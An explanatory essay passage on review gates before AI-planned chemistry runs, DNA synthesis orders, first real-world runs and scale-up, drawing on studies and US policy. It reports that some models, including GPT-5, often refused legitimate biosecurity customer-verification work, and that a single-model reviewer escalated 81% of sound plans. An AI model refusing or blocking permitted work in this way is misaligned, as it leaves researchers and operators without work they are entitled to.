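Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could review a synthesis plan just before a run. They took 34 published procedures and prepared three sets of laboratory records for each, making 102 cases. The plan is the same in all three sets, and only one record changes. If the records show that the laboratory meets every requirement, the reviewer should approve the plan. If a decisive fact is missing, the reviewer should escalate to a person. If a record contradicts the plan, the reviewer should reject it, even if other facts are missing, because more information can't fix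 a conflict.

In one case, the plan calls for 120.5 mL of a reagent solution. The volume is useful only if the chemist knows the solution's titre, the concentration of active reagent. At 0.48 moles per litre, that volume delivers the 0.058 moles the reaction needs. At 0.20 moles per litre, it delivers 0.024 moles, only 42% of the target. In the middle version, the batch certificate names the reagent and the method used to measure the titre but omits the result. The plan might be good, and a person could find out by checking the bottle or repeating the measurement.

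The study compared three reviewers, all built from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. One was a single call to Sol, the most capable of those models. Another was a committee called ChemConsensus, in which specialist agents for toxicity, fire, equipment and other hazards reported to an arbiter.

The third, ChemTriage, works from a ledger. A cheaper model, Terra, lists each requirement beside the record that bears on it and marks the requirement as established, unresolved or contradicted. If an explicit success criterion is unresolved or contradicted, the review ends and no later model can overturn the finding. Otherwise, a second model, Sol, fills in its own ledger from the same records without seeing Terra's. If the two ledgers disagree about a constraint or a requirement implied by the goal, the stricter finding normally counts. But if only Terra found a problem, Sol is called again to decide whether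 it should block the run. An ordinary program then rejects the plan if any active requirement is contradicted, escalates it if any is unresolved, and approves it only if all are established.

Some reviews failed to finish, so the totals differ:

| | Single model | Committee | ChemTriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 5 of 32 | 15 of 29 | 13 of 34 |
| Plans with a missing fact escalated | 28 of 33 | 4 of 28 | 28 of 33 |
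| Conflicting plans rejected | 26 of 33 | 22 of 29 | 30 of 33 |
| Average of the three rates | 59.8% | 47.3% | 71.3% |
| Model cost for all 102 requests | $21 | $187 | $16 |
| Average time per request | 2 min 40 s | 20 min | 2 min 10 s |

The single model did well at spotting missing facts, but it also escalated 81% of the sound plans. It asked for help almost regardless of what the records contained. The committee usually gave a firm answer when it should have asked a question. ChemTriage had the best average, but it wrongly approved the plan with the missing titre. Terra's review failed on that case, and Sol, working alone from the ledger instructions, approved the plan. The single-model reviewer, which was also Sol but with a shorter prompt, had escalated it.

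#### What the false holds would cost

ChemTriage stopped 60 of the 66 flawed plans (91%), but also 21 of the 34 sound ones (62%). Two-thirds of the test plans were flawed, a share that few working laboratories would have. If only one plan in 100 were flawed, ChemTriage would stop about 9 flawed plans and 610 sound ones out of every 1,000. The chemist reviewing the stopped plans would find a real problem in about one of every 69, and long runs of harmless cases make people more likely to miss the rare flawed one.

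Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on what a false hold costs, since the automated review itself costs about 16 cents. If a chemist can clear each hold for $50 by looking up one number, false holds cost about $31 per plan. With one bad plan in 100, the gate saves money if a bad run loses more than about $3,400. A fire would easily cost more than that, but a failed reaction with cheap reagents might not. If clearing a hold costs $2,000, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to about $135,000.

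Rejections were more reliable than escalations. ChemTriage rejected none of the 67 plans that were sound or only missing a fact, although with so few cases the true rate of such errors could be as high as 4.5%. An operator might therefore send rejected plans straight back to the planning software and keep the chemist's time for escalations.

#### Better paperwork helped more than a second reviewer

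Asking Sol to fill in a ledger instead of giving a short verdict raised its score from 25 to 29 correct out of 30. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because these cases were used to develop the system and the new prompt also changed the instructions and output format. But the result fits the earlier finding that permission checkers improved when the user's request stated which objects the agent could touch.

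The second review added little accuracy. In the main test, 37 plans went on to further checks after Terra's. Those checks corrected five wrong verdicts but made four right ones wrong. They reduced bad approvals from eight to five but added two false holds. ChemTriage and the single-model reviewer gave the same wrong answer on 18 of the 19 cases that both got wrong. They share a model, so an operator shouldn't count them as two independent reviewers.

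Most of the remaining errors were in judging which facts mattered before the run. The models were right at least 94% of the time when given a single quantity to check. When given the whole plan, they sometimes treated a record of a pressure vessel's availability as proof that the vessel could run at the required settings. In a development case, ChemTriage required X-ray data on a product that the laboratory hadn't made yet. A requirement ledger should therefore state when each fact has to be known, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

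### A rejection that became an approval

The committee's worst failure happened after its models had finished reasoning. In one case, the laboratory had allocated less of three reagents than the published procedure required, and set a lower temperature and a shorter reaction time. The arbiter listed two blocking problems and recommended rejecting the plan, but the committee's final output was "approve".

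The cause was an ordinary piece of code that combined the reports. It kept an objection only if the objection was tied to a specific record or published claim in the right format. The objections didn't qualify, so the code discarded them. With no objections left, it approved by default, whatever the arbiter had said. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the specialist reports fixed and feeding the code each possible verdict. The code approved whether the verdict was approve, escalate or reject.

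They then changed the code to keep the arbiter's objections. In a comparison on ten development cases, bad approvals fell from three of six to one of six, while false holds rose from one of four to three of four. Ten cases are too few to give reliable rates, but they show that a few lines of code can move a gate from lenient to strict without any change to its reviewers.

A laboratory that tested only its reviewers would miss this kind of fault. To find it, someone has to disconnect the robot, run the whole system on a plan that the reviewer is certain to reject, and check whether the last step withholds permission.

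#### Records are not reactions

The test used only written records and nobody ran the reactions, so it can't show whether ChemTriage would prevent accidents. The reviewers also had to take each record as true. If a reagent has decomposed since someone measured it, the certificate will still give the old concentration and a careful reviewer will still approve the plan. A laboratory could reduce this risk by measuring critical reagents again just before the run.

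The wording of the records may also have made the cases easier than real ones. Language models helped draft the descriptions, and chemists checked them. When the researchers gave a simple word-counting program only the record that had changed, it picked the correct answer in 92 of 102 cases. ChemTriage had a harder job because nobody told it which record mattered, but real laboratory notes probably give fewer clues. Each reviewer also saw each main case only once. In a separate test with three repeats, about one case in nine got a different decision on at least one repeat.

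### A gate at the DNA supplier

Many biology pipelines order their DNA from outside companies. In Anthropic's protein campaigns, for example, people placed synthesis orders for the designs Claude produced. The company can refuse an order, which adds a check outside the pipeline.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes how this gate works. When a new customer signs up, the supplier checks the person's name against watchlists, confirms their institution and email domain, and asks what the DNA is for. When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and flags any match. A flagged order may still be legitimate, because vaccine researchers and makers of diagnostic tests often need DNA from dangerous organisms. A staff member then looks for evidence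 of a legitimate use, such as earlier publications, a grant award or a biosafety approval, and decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more documents.

The main advantage of a gate at the supplier is its independence, since neither the agent that designs a protein nor a manager in a hurry can release the order. One supplier's gate also covers every pipeline that buys from it, whichever AI model produced the design. The gate comes after the pipeline has discarded thousands of designs and before anyone has made the remaining ones.

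However, a supplier sees only the sequence and the customer, not the pipeline's goal or what the laboratory will do with the DNA. Screening checks for dangerous products but doesn't test whether a design will work. An order for the 120 proteins against mature GDF-8, the target that clumped in testing, would have passed. A supplier's check therefore can't replace the design review or the recipe check.

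Some industries also lack a supplier that can tell what will be made. A synthetic DNA supplier can read the design because the order contains it, but the companies that sell building blocks to the laser-molecule laboratory can't tell which compound the robot will make from them.

Customers may not want the sequences they order to be read too widely. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that sequences can be valuable trade secrets and that suppliers generally promise not to share them with third parties. This is one reason many suppliers prefer to screen orders themselves.

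### False alarms, cost and turnaround

Published false-alarm figures vary because they count different things. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that suppliers flag about 5% of orders for synthetic DNA, and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, ran an automated screener on more than 150,000 real orders. Over 99% passed, and 0.85% matched a controlled organism or a human virus. *Sensitivity study interpreting nucleic acid sequence screening* classified 90–92% of sequences as carrying no risk and another 7–9% as sequences of concern that no regulation covers. A supplier's flag rate therefore depends a good deal on whether it flags only regulated sequences or a wider set.

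A flag can be correct, since a vaccine laboratory may really have ordered part of a dangerous virus. But someone has to spend time reviewing each one. If a review takes three hours, a supplier that flags 5% of orders needs 150 hours of staff time per 1,000 orders. At 0.85%, it needs about 26 hours.

This labour accounts for most of the cost. Acelas and colleagues cite estimates that, for gene-length orders, checking the sequence costs £0.10 per order and checking the customer costs £0.95. For flagged orders alone, the figures are £0.53 and £73. If customer checks cost money only when an order is flagged, these figures imply that about one order in 77 is flagged, which is closer to Baum and colleagues' rate than to the 5%. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many organisations commenting on US guidance also named manual review of false positives as the greatest cost. As a partial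 remedy, the guidance now recommends that customers declare sequences of concern and send proof of their legitimacy when they order.

The delay is small for most customers. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biology researchers, suppliers in many places deliver short pieces of DNA within 24 hours and gene-length DNA in about a week. If 5% of orders wait four hours for a review, the average delay is 12 minutes per order, which hardly matters to a laboratory waiting a week for a gene. The delay is worse for a customer whose order is flagged, particularly if the supplier needs documents from a university office, and a four-hour review could easily make a 24-hour delivery late.

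#### Letting AI gather the evidence

Acelas and colleagues tested whether language models could do the searches involved in customer checks. They built 41 profiles based on real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The models checked the person's institution and email domain, searched sanctions lists and looked for relevant earlier work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to specialised databases, made the correct call on 90.2% of the checks, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. The AI-assisted process cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's final decision on the order, while a person working alone cost $14.04. The researchers left out several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

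The two experts were coauthors of the study, and one of them builds screening software for a living. The grader also knew which answers came from people and which from models. A sample of 41 is too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. The study measured only how well the screeners gathered evidence, not whether anyone made the right decision about shipping.

That last gap matters because the savings leave little time for the decision. The searches cost about $0.23 per customer, which leaves roughly $0.95 of the $1.18 for the human reviewer, or about a minute at the study's rate of $54 an hour. A minute may be enough to confirm that a well-known virologist works at her university. But a reviewer who spends a minute on each tidy AI summary in a long series, nearly all of them harmless, is in much the same position as the testers who clicked through Claude Code's prompts.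 A supplier that adopts this method should plant a few test orders and measure how many its staff stop.

### The US policy of November 2026

Suppliers in the United States began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the following years, and government guidance came later. In 2023, the health department's guidance still only recommended that suppliers check the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them (HHS, 2023).

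On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which makes screening a condition of federal funding. Organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) only from certified companies, called Adherent Suppliers. The Congressional Research Service notes that responsibility falls on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. The policy complements the July 2026 policy on high-risk research.

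According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, a supplier must meet four requirements to qualify. It must send the orders that the policy covers to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, verify its customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep its records for at least eight years. The federal health and agriculture departments will maintain a public list of qualifying suppliers.

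Under the 2024 framework, which the new policy replaces, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). EBRC (2025) had asked for this kind of outside assessment, which lets the government measure the catch rate directly instead of relying on suppliers' assurances.

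#### Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench

Some laboratories make DNA on the premises with benchtop synthesisers, so no supplier sees each sequence. This could have removed the outside check for a self-driving laboratory, whose software could design a sequence and make it in the same room.

The policy builds the check into the DNA synthesiser itself. NTI explains that the 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these devices, whereas the new rules also require the device to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The rules allow limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. Baum and colleagues argue for the same principle by comparing synthesisers to printers that detect banknotes and won't copy them. Because a missing authorisation stops the job, an agent in a self-driving laboratory can't skip the check by changing its own plan.

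#### Deadlines and penalties

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027, so in December 2026 most of the system doesn't exist yet. An organisation that violates them can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control who buys DNA and from where.

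### The dispute over coverage

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes several biosecurity researchers, who mostly welcomed the policy but wished it went further. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but objected that it covers only researchers with federal funding. He hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers.

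Some suppliers will probably screen every order, since one process may be simpler to run than two. But the policy only says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and NTI points out that nothing enforces this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a careful competitor has to charge more to cover the cost. NTI therefore wants Congress to extend verified screening to every supplier and every manufacturer of benchtop machines. Both chambers have bills, which NTI suggests merging. A law would also be harder for a later administration to undo than an executive policy.

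Unusually, much of the gene synthesis industry wants to be regulated. In June 2026, members of its main trade group signed an open letter to Congress calling for mandatory screening. Scientists also signed, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that former White House officials did too. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, makes a similar case in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, arguing that screening is practical and that all suppliers should compete under the same rules.

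Firms that already screen would gain from a rule that raises their rivals' costs, which is one reason for caution. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that a mandate could leave small suppliers less competitive, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards make capture less likely, and that screening software is cheap while skilled review of flagged orders is the expensive part. If so, making that review cheaper would help small suppliers more than exempting them from screening, which would also leave a gap in screening.

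Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out two other gaps, according to 王. The policy applies only within the United States, and its rules for benchtop machines cover only new devices. It encourages manufacturers to take back older ones but doesn't require them to. Hopkins is more hopeful about the international gap, suggesting that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because a pandemic can start naturally.

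### Paying for the gate and keeping it current

The policy gives NIST extensive work without guaranteeing funding. NTI notes that the agency's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* had already urged the government to fund NIST's work on AI and biosecurity. A shortfall could cause false holds nationwide. Researchers may buy only from listed suppliers, and suppliers need verified screeners, so if NIST falls behind, either the deadlines will slip or laboratories will wait for ordinary DNA. Esvelt also expects the policy to add substantially to the workload of biosafety officers at research institutions.

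Screening standards will need updates after NIST issues them. A 2025 Microsoft-led study in *Science* examined how screening tools handled protein sequences that AI had redesigned. Its policy lesson was that the tools need updating as design software improves. A supplier that keeps the same screening process can therefore see its catch rate fall as the designs it receives change. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) accordingly called for regular updates to the standards.

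The national policy requires a review at least every four years. NTI proposes that a law should require one every two years and that NIST should test screeners against AI-designed sequences. AI is developing so quickly that NIST would have to update its tests between formal reviews even on a two-year schedule. IFP's June 2026 strategy, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, proposes a 2030 goal of having 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, while keeping DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

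## Pausing before the first real-world run

A gene can pass its supplier's screening, an engine can come off the printer intact and a program can build without errors, yet each may fail the first time someone uses it. Before that first use, a fault mostly wastes materials and machine time. In the first real run, it can harm a patient or a test crew, or damage a working instrument or a company's customer records.

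The reviewer also has more to examine at this point, including any faults that the build introduced. At the design stage she had only a drawing of the rocket engine's cooling channels, but now she can push water through them and measure the flow. Similarly, a chemist can test the purity of the compound that the robot made.

Measurements can still mislead. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected ring-shaped by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass, so the standard mass analysis did not distinguish them. The system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR, which reveals a molecule's structure. The laser-molecule laboratory also identifies its products by mass, so it could make a similar mistake, although it separates each sample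 into its components first.

### Permission and containment

Permission is a reviewer's judgment that the run should go ahead. Containment is whatever limits the damage if the reviewer is wrong, such as a blast wall around a test stand or a read-only database account. In the gate formula, a better reviewer raises the catch rate, d, while containment lowers the loss, L.

In March 2006, the British regulator had authorised a drug trial in London, but the doctors left too little time between the first doses. They gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that had never been tested in humans but had seemed safe in animals. The dose was about a 500th of the amount that animals had tolerated. The doctors started the infusions roughly ten minutes apart, and within 90 minutes all six men were having a severe immune reaction. The men suffered organ failure and needed intensive care, but they all survived.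 Dosing one man and waiting a day would probably have reduced the number of victims from six to one, even though the regulator had wrongly passed the trial. European guidance now recommends staggering the first doses in this way.

### From rules to a working laboratory

The Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, lets students control a robot arm and its surrounding instruments with short Python scripts. The arm has broken the glass door of the lab's powder-dosing machine because a programmer forgot the command to open it. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks each command just before the equipment carries it out.

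RABIT's safety rules come from three months of recorded commands, the checks in existing scripts and the advice of the Hein Lab's researchers. Eleven rules should suit most laboratories, such as those that forbid the arm to enter a machine whose door is closed or a hotplate to exceed its temperature limit. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, such as the rule that liquid is added to a container only after the solid. Before each command, RABIT checks that the current state of the equipment allows it. Afterwards, it compares the new state with the expected one and stops the experiment if they differ.

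The researchers then tested RABIT in three settings, each closer to real work:

- In simulation, they modelled the instruments as boxes and checked whether the arm's path would hit one. Nothing could break, but the results were the least accurate.
- On a low-cost testbed, two educational robot arms moved among cardboard mock-ups and toy devices. This allowed real collisions with little damage.
- In the production laboratory, a researcher set up RABIT on the actual equipment and deliberately tried unsafe actions.

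RABIT caught every violation that its developers staged to trigger a particular rule. In a harder test, a collaborator acted as a careless programmer and introduced 16 bugs into scripts for the testbed. RABIT caught 8 of them at first, 12 after its developers made changes, and 13 with the help of the simulator. It raised no false alarms.

Several of the misses came from things RABIT could not sense or had not modelled. It missed a collision between the two arms because they used separate coordinate systems, and converting them to a shared one left an average error of 3 cm. The developers worked around this by letting only one arm move at a time or by giving each arm its own zone. RABIT also failed to allow for the length of a vial in the gripper, so the vial hit the platform and broke, a fault the developers also fixed. But with no camera or pressure sensor, RABIT could not detect when the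 arm had failed to pick up a vial, and the experiment carried on without it.

The simulator was most useful for catching a less obvious fault. When a script sent one of the arms to a position it could not reach, the arm skipped that position and went directly to the next one. If the skipped position was there to steer the arm around an object, the arm would hit the object. RABIT raised an alarm only when the researchers replayed the movement in simulation.

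After the changes, but without the simulator, the catches broke down as follows:

| Possible damage | Bugs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, platform or inexpensive objects | 6 | 4 |
| Damage to expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

This is better than the overall 75% when weighted by repair cost, but it leaves out injuries because RABIT does not account for people standing near the arm.

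The first result (8 of 16) is a better guide than the last to how well RABIT would detect a new kind of bug, because the developers made their changes after seeing what it had missed. With only 16 bugs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues also warn against treating their detection rate as the chance of catching unsafe behaviour in ordinary use.

The checks are fast. The rules alone add about 0.03 seconds per command, and the simulator adds about 2 seconds, mostly because of its graphical interface. A script with 1,000 commands would take about 30 seconds longer with the rules and 33 minutes with the simulator, compared with a day for the human review in the earlier laboratory example.

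Setting up RABIT took more work. In the production laboratory, one researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team spent another four correcting the entries. One entry gave a location with a minus sign instead of a plus. An error like that makes RABIT check each movement against an incorrect description of the laboratory, so a person needs to test the set-up before relying on it. RABIT then caught all the unsafe actions that this researcher tried, though one person's trial is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

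### What Safe-SDL proposes

*Safe-SDL* describes a more elaborate sequence. The planning software submits a request, and the system reserves the equipment and records its current state. It then simulates the whole operation in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory updated with sensor readings. If the simulation stays within the safety limits, the robot carries out the operation, and the system confirms that the result matches the plan. A failure at any stage aborts the operation.

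The framework adds containment during the run through a control barrier function, which restricts how quickly a system may approach a limit. For a reactor that must stay below 100 °C, one such rule is:

permitted temperature rise per minute = γ × (100 − current temperature)

The constant γ (gamma) sets how cautious the controller is. With γ = 0.1, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C a minute at 80 °C, but by only 0.1 °C a minute at 99 °C. If the AI commands a rise of 5 °C a minute at 80 °C, the controller delivers 2 °C a minute, the closest permitted rate. Under this rule the reactor can approach 100 °C but never reach it. The guarantee fails if the model of the reactor is wrong, or if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

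In one example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the system rejects the request, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. This shows how the sequence should work, but a single example can't show how often the system would catch dangerous requests. The framework's other support comes from existing systems and from benchmarks in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. Those results are a reason to want a safeguard outside the model, but they don't measure how well this one works.

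*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) is also a perspective, not a test. It compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and argues for making safety a priority as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. Of the three works, only the RABIT study measured how many planted faults a safeguard caught.

*Safe-SDL* would also let a laboratory earn more autonomy by operating without an incident, typically for hundreds of runs. By the rule for clean records given earlier, 300 such runs would show with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 1%. That may be enough for dissolving salt in water, but it is weak evidence of safety for a reaction that could injure someone.

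### Starting up a chemical plant

Chemical manufacturers in the United States must by law pause before starting up certain plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard requires a pre-startup safety review for a new plant that will handle highly hazardous chemicals. An existing plant needs the same review after a modification significant enough to change its process safety information, the file that describes its chemicals, technology and equipment.

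Before the chemicals enter, the employer must confirm that the construction and equipment match the design specifications. The employer must also have adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures, and everyone who will run the process must have finished training. Engineers must have analysed the hazards of a new plant and dealt with the resulting recommendations, or followed the plant's procedure for managing changes if it is a modified one.

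Suppose engineers add a cooling line to a reactor, and a fitter installs one of its valves backwards. A design review would miss this because the drawing is correct. Someone who walks along the pipe with the drawing can find the mistake while the line is still empty. Operators often also run water through new equipment, which reveals leaks and faulty pumps. But water doesn't react, so this test can't show whether the cooling system will cope with the heat of the real process.

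The standard sets no minimum waiting time and does not require anyone outside the company to approve the startup, so a manager under pressure can start too soon. In August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Staff were restarting a unit after installing a new control system and replacing the vessel. The US Chemical Safety Board found that they had begun before completing the pre-startup review and equipment checks, and that operators had bypassed safety devices.

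### Rehearsing software

Software teams can rehearse a first run in a staging environment or with a dry run. A staging environment is a copy of the live system, usually with artificial or reduced data, where a team can try a new version before customers use it. In a dry run, a program lists the changes it would make without making them. A reviewer can spot "delete 40,000 customer records" on that list much more easily than they could work it out from the code.

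Both methods can miss faults because the rehearsal differs from the real run. Suppose a change locks a table of payments while it updates every row. The update takes a fifth of a second on a staging copy with 10,000 rows, so nobody notices the lock. At that speed, it would take nearly 17 minutes on the live table, which has 50 million rows, and customers couldn't pay in the meantime. Live records may also contain odd values that are missing from the test data. Copying the real data into staging helps with both problems, but a leak from the staging system can then expose real customers' data.

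A dry run also goes out of date. If a clean-up script lists 12 unwanted files in the morning and another team saves a backup to the same folder at lunchtime, the script may delete 13 files in the afternoon. Limiting the approval to the 12 listed files prevents this. Terraform, a tool for configuring cloud servers, can save a plan and will not apply it if its record of the system has since changed.

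Sometimes the live machines don't match one another. In 2012, a technician at the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held old code, which the new orders activated. That server sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A staging test of the new software could have passed, because the fault was on the server that didn't have it. Comparing the software versions on all eight servers would have found the problem in seconds.

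Staging is still useful for catching ordinary faults. But most respondents in VentureBeat's August survey whose organisations test AI systems had seen a system pass its tests and then fail in use, so passing in staging is a poor reason to give a new version unlimited access. A team can first run the new version on copies of live requests and discard its answers, or start with a canary release.

### The 30-day wait for a new drug

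US drug regulation has a pause of known length before the first run. A company or researcher that wants to test a new drug in people must usually submit an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application takes effect 30 calendar days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold or says earlier that the trial may proceed. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, a clinical hold can delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running.

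The sponsor can therefore begin the trial on day 30 if FDA hasn't responded. In construction terms, this is closer to a witness point than a hold point, although the sponsor needs FDA's permission to start earlier. The deadline keeps sponsors from waiting indefinitely, but it also lets a trial begin when an overloaded reviewer misses it.

#### How often trials are held

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Problems with the drug's chemistry and manufacturing were the most common reasons for a hold, ahead of problems with the planned trial or the animal toxicology.

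Hold rates vary by product and over time. About a quarter of plant-based drug applications received through 2020 were initially held or withdrawn, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*. For biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies, the hold rate fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% as of the third quarter of 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024).

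The official attributed the fall in holds to earlier meetings with sponsors, staff training and new internal procedures for imposing holds. Earlier meetings could have led sponsors to send in better applications. But the new procedures could have led reviewers to hold fewer applications of the same quality, in which case the fall would not show that first trials had become safer. A study by current and former FDA officials found that a pilot programme in 2023–2024 had reduced holds on gene therapies, Inside Health Policy reported in 2025.

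Raw counts can give a different impression because they can rise when sponsors submit more applications. The drug centre's holds reached 380 in fiscal 2022, a 12-year high according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*, but this total may include trials that were already running.

#### What the wait costs

If the 1,285 applications that FDA did not hold in 2013 each waited the full 30 days, they waited about 38,500 days in total, or 308 days for each application it did hold. How much this delayed trials depends on what else the sponsors could have been doing in that time. Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* (2026), notes that most ethics reviews now happen after FDA clears the application. If the ethics board and the hospital's lawyers did their work during the 30 days, FDA's review might add little or no delay.

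The 30-day wait is also a small part of the whole process, about 4% of the two years that, according to Nguyen, it often takes to get from a first formal meeting with FDA to the start of a trial. But the possibility of a hold adds time before the 30 days begin. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) argues that sponsors who fear a hold routinely submit more data than a first trial needs.

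In September 2026, the FDA launched a pilot to shorten the path to a first human trial (FDA, 2026). Sponsors work with outside research institutions and get the agency's comments on parts of the application as they finish them. FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) suggests that some sponsors might receive permission before day 30, while the agency keeps its power to impose a hold. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, explains that the formal 30-day period stays the same and that some of the largest time savings may come from running ethics review and contract work in parallel.

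MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supports the plan's goal but warns that the outside institutions could add cost, complexity and conflicts of interest. An adviser paid by the sponsor has a reason to give the answer the sponsor wants. FDA aims to choose the participants by 18 December 2026, so it's too early to know whether the pilot reduces holds or delay.

### When the run is the best review

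Sometimes the quickest way to find a fault is to run the artifact somewhere it can do little harm. Running LEAP 71's spike engine on a test stand revealed a start-up problem that another day of studying the geometry might have missed.

The gate formula supports this for well-contained runs. Suppose a faulty engine causes a $500,000 loss on an open test stand but only $50,000 behind a blast wall. As before, one engine in a hundred is faulty, the reviewer catches 89% of faults, correcting a fault at this stage costs $20,000, and review, waiting and false holds cost $699 per engine. On the open stand, the pause saves a net $3,600 or so per engine. Behind the wall, catching faults saves an average of only $267 per engine after correction costs, so the pause loses $432. It would pay for itself there only if the wall failed in more than about 11% of tests with faulty engines.

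The same mistake can cause both the fault and the failure of containment. An agent with the wrong password may treat a live database as staging and delete real records. Two robot arms may have zones that look separate on the screen but overlap on the bench. A person's time is therefore better spent checking the containment before a series of runs, and after any change to it, than approving each run. Automatic checks could then handle the individual experiments in a low-hazard campaign, such as measuring how well harmless compounds dissolve in water.

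This argument doesn't extend to runs that could do irreversible harm even on a small scale. Giving a drug to one volunteer limits how many people it can hurt, but not how badly it can hurt that volunteer. An engineered organism may spread beyond the first test site, and a script can delete the only copy of a dataset in a single run. In these cases a human reviewer should decide whether the run goes ahead, after rehearsals have supplied as much evidence as they safely can. If a team can make the harm reversible, for example by backing up the dataset and checking that the backup restores, it may not need the pause.

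## Pausing before scale-up or full release

Scale-up usually increases exposure more than any earlier transition. A fault in a first run can hurt only the people and equipment nearby, but after scale-up it can reach everyone who uses the product. A coding agent's bug fix might go from 1% of a company's users to all of them within minutes, and a factory that has made one bracket from a drawing might make another 10,000.

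This pause is also the first point at which a reviewer can see how the artifact performed in real use. She may now have crash reports, test firings or batches from the plant, whereas before the first run she had a prediction, a recipe or a measurement of an unused artifact. Her decision depends on how far the results of a small run apply to a large one.

### How much a small run can prove

If a fault appears independently in a share q of uses, the chance that n uses will reveal it at least once is:

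1 − (1 − q)^n

For a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 uses give a 95% chance of seeing it. The chance falls quickly for rarer faults, which can still cause many failures in a large release:

| Fault appears once in | Chance that 3,000 uses reveal it | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 uses | 95% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 uses | 26% | 1,000 |
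| 100,000 uses | 3% | 100 |

This arithmetic assumes that one failure is enough to expose the fault, but live systems also fail for unrelated reasons. If 0.1% of requests fail anyway and a new version adds another 0.1%, a team needs about 16,000 requests to have a 95% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The uses must also be independent. Thirty testers who each open an app 100 times produce 3,000 uses. But if the app crashes only on a phone model that one person in 1,000 owns, the chance that any of the testers has that model is about 3%.

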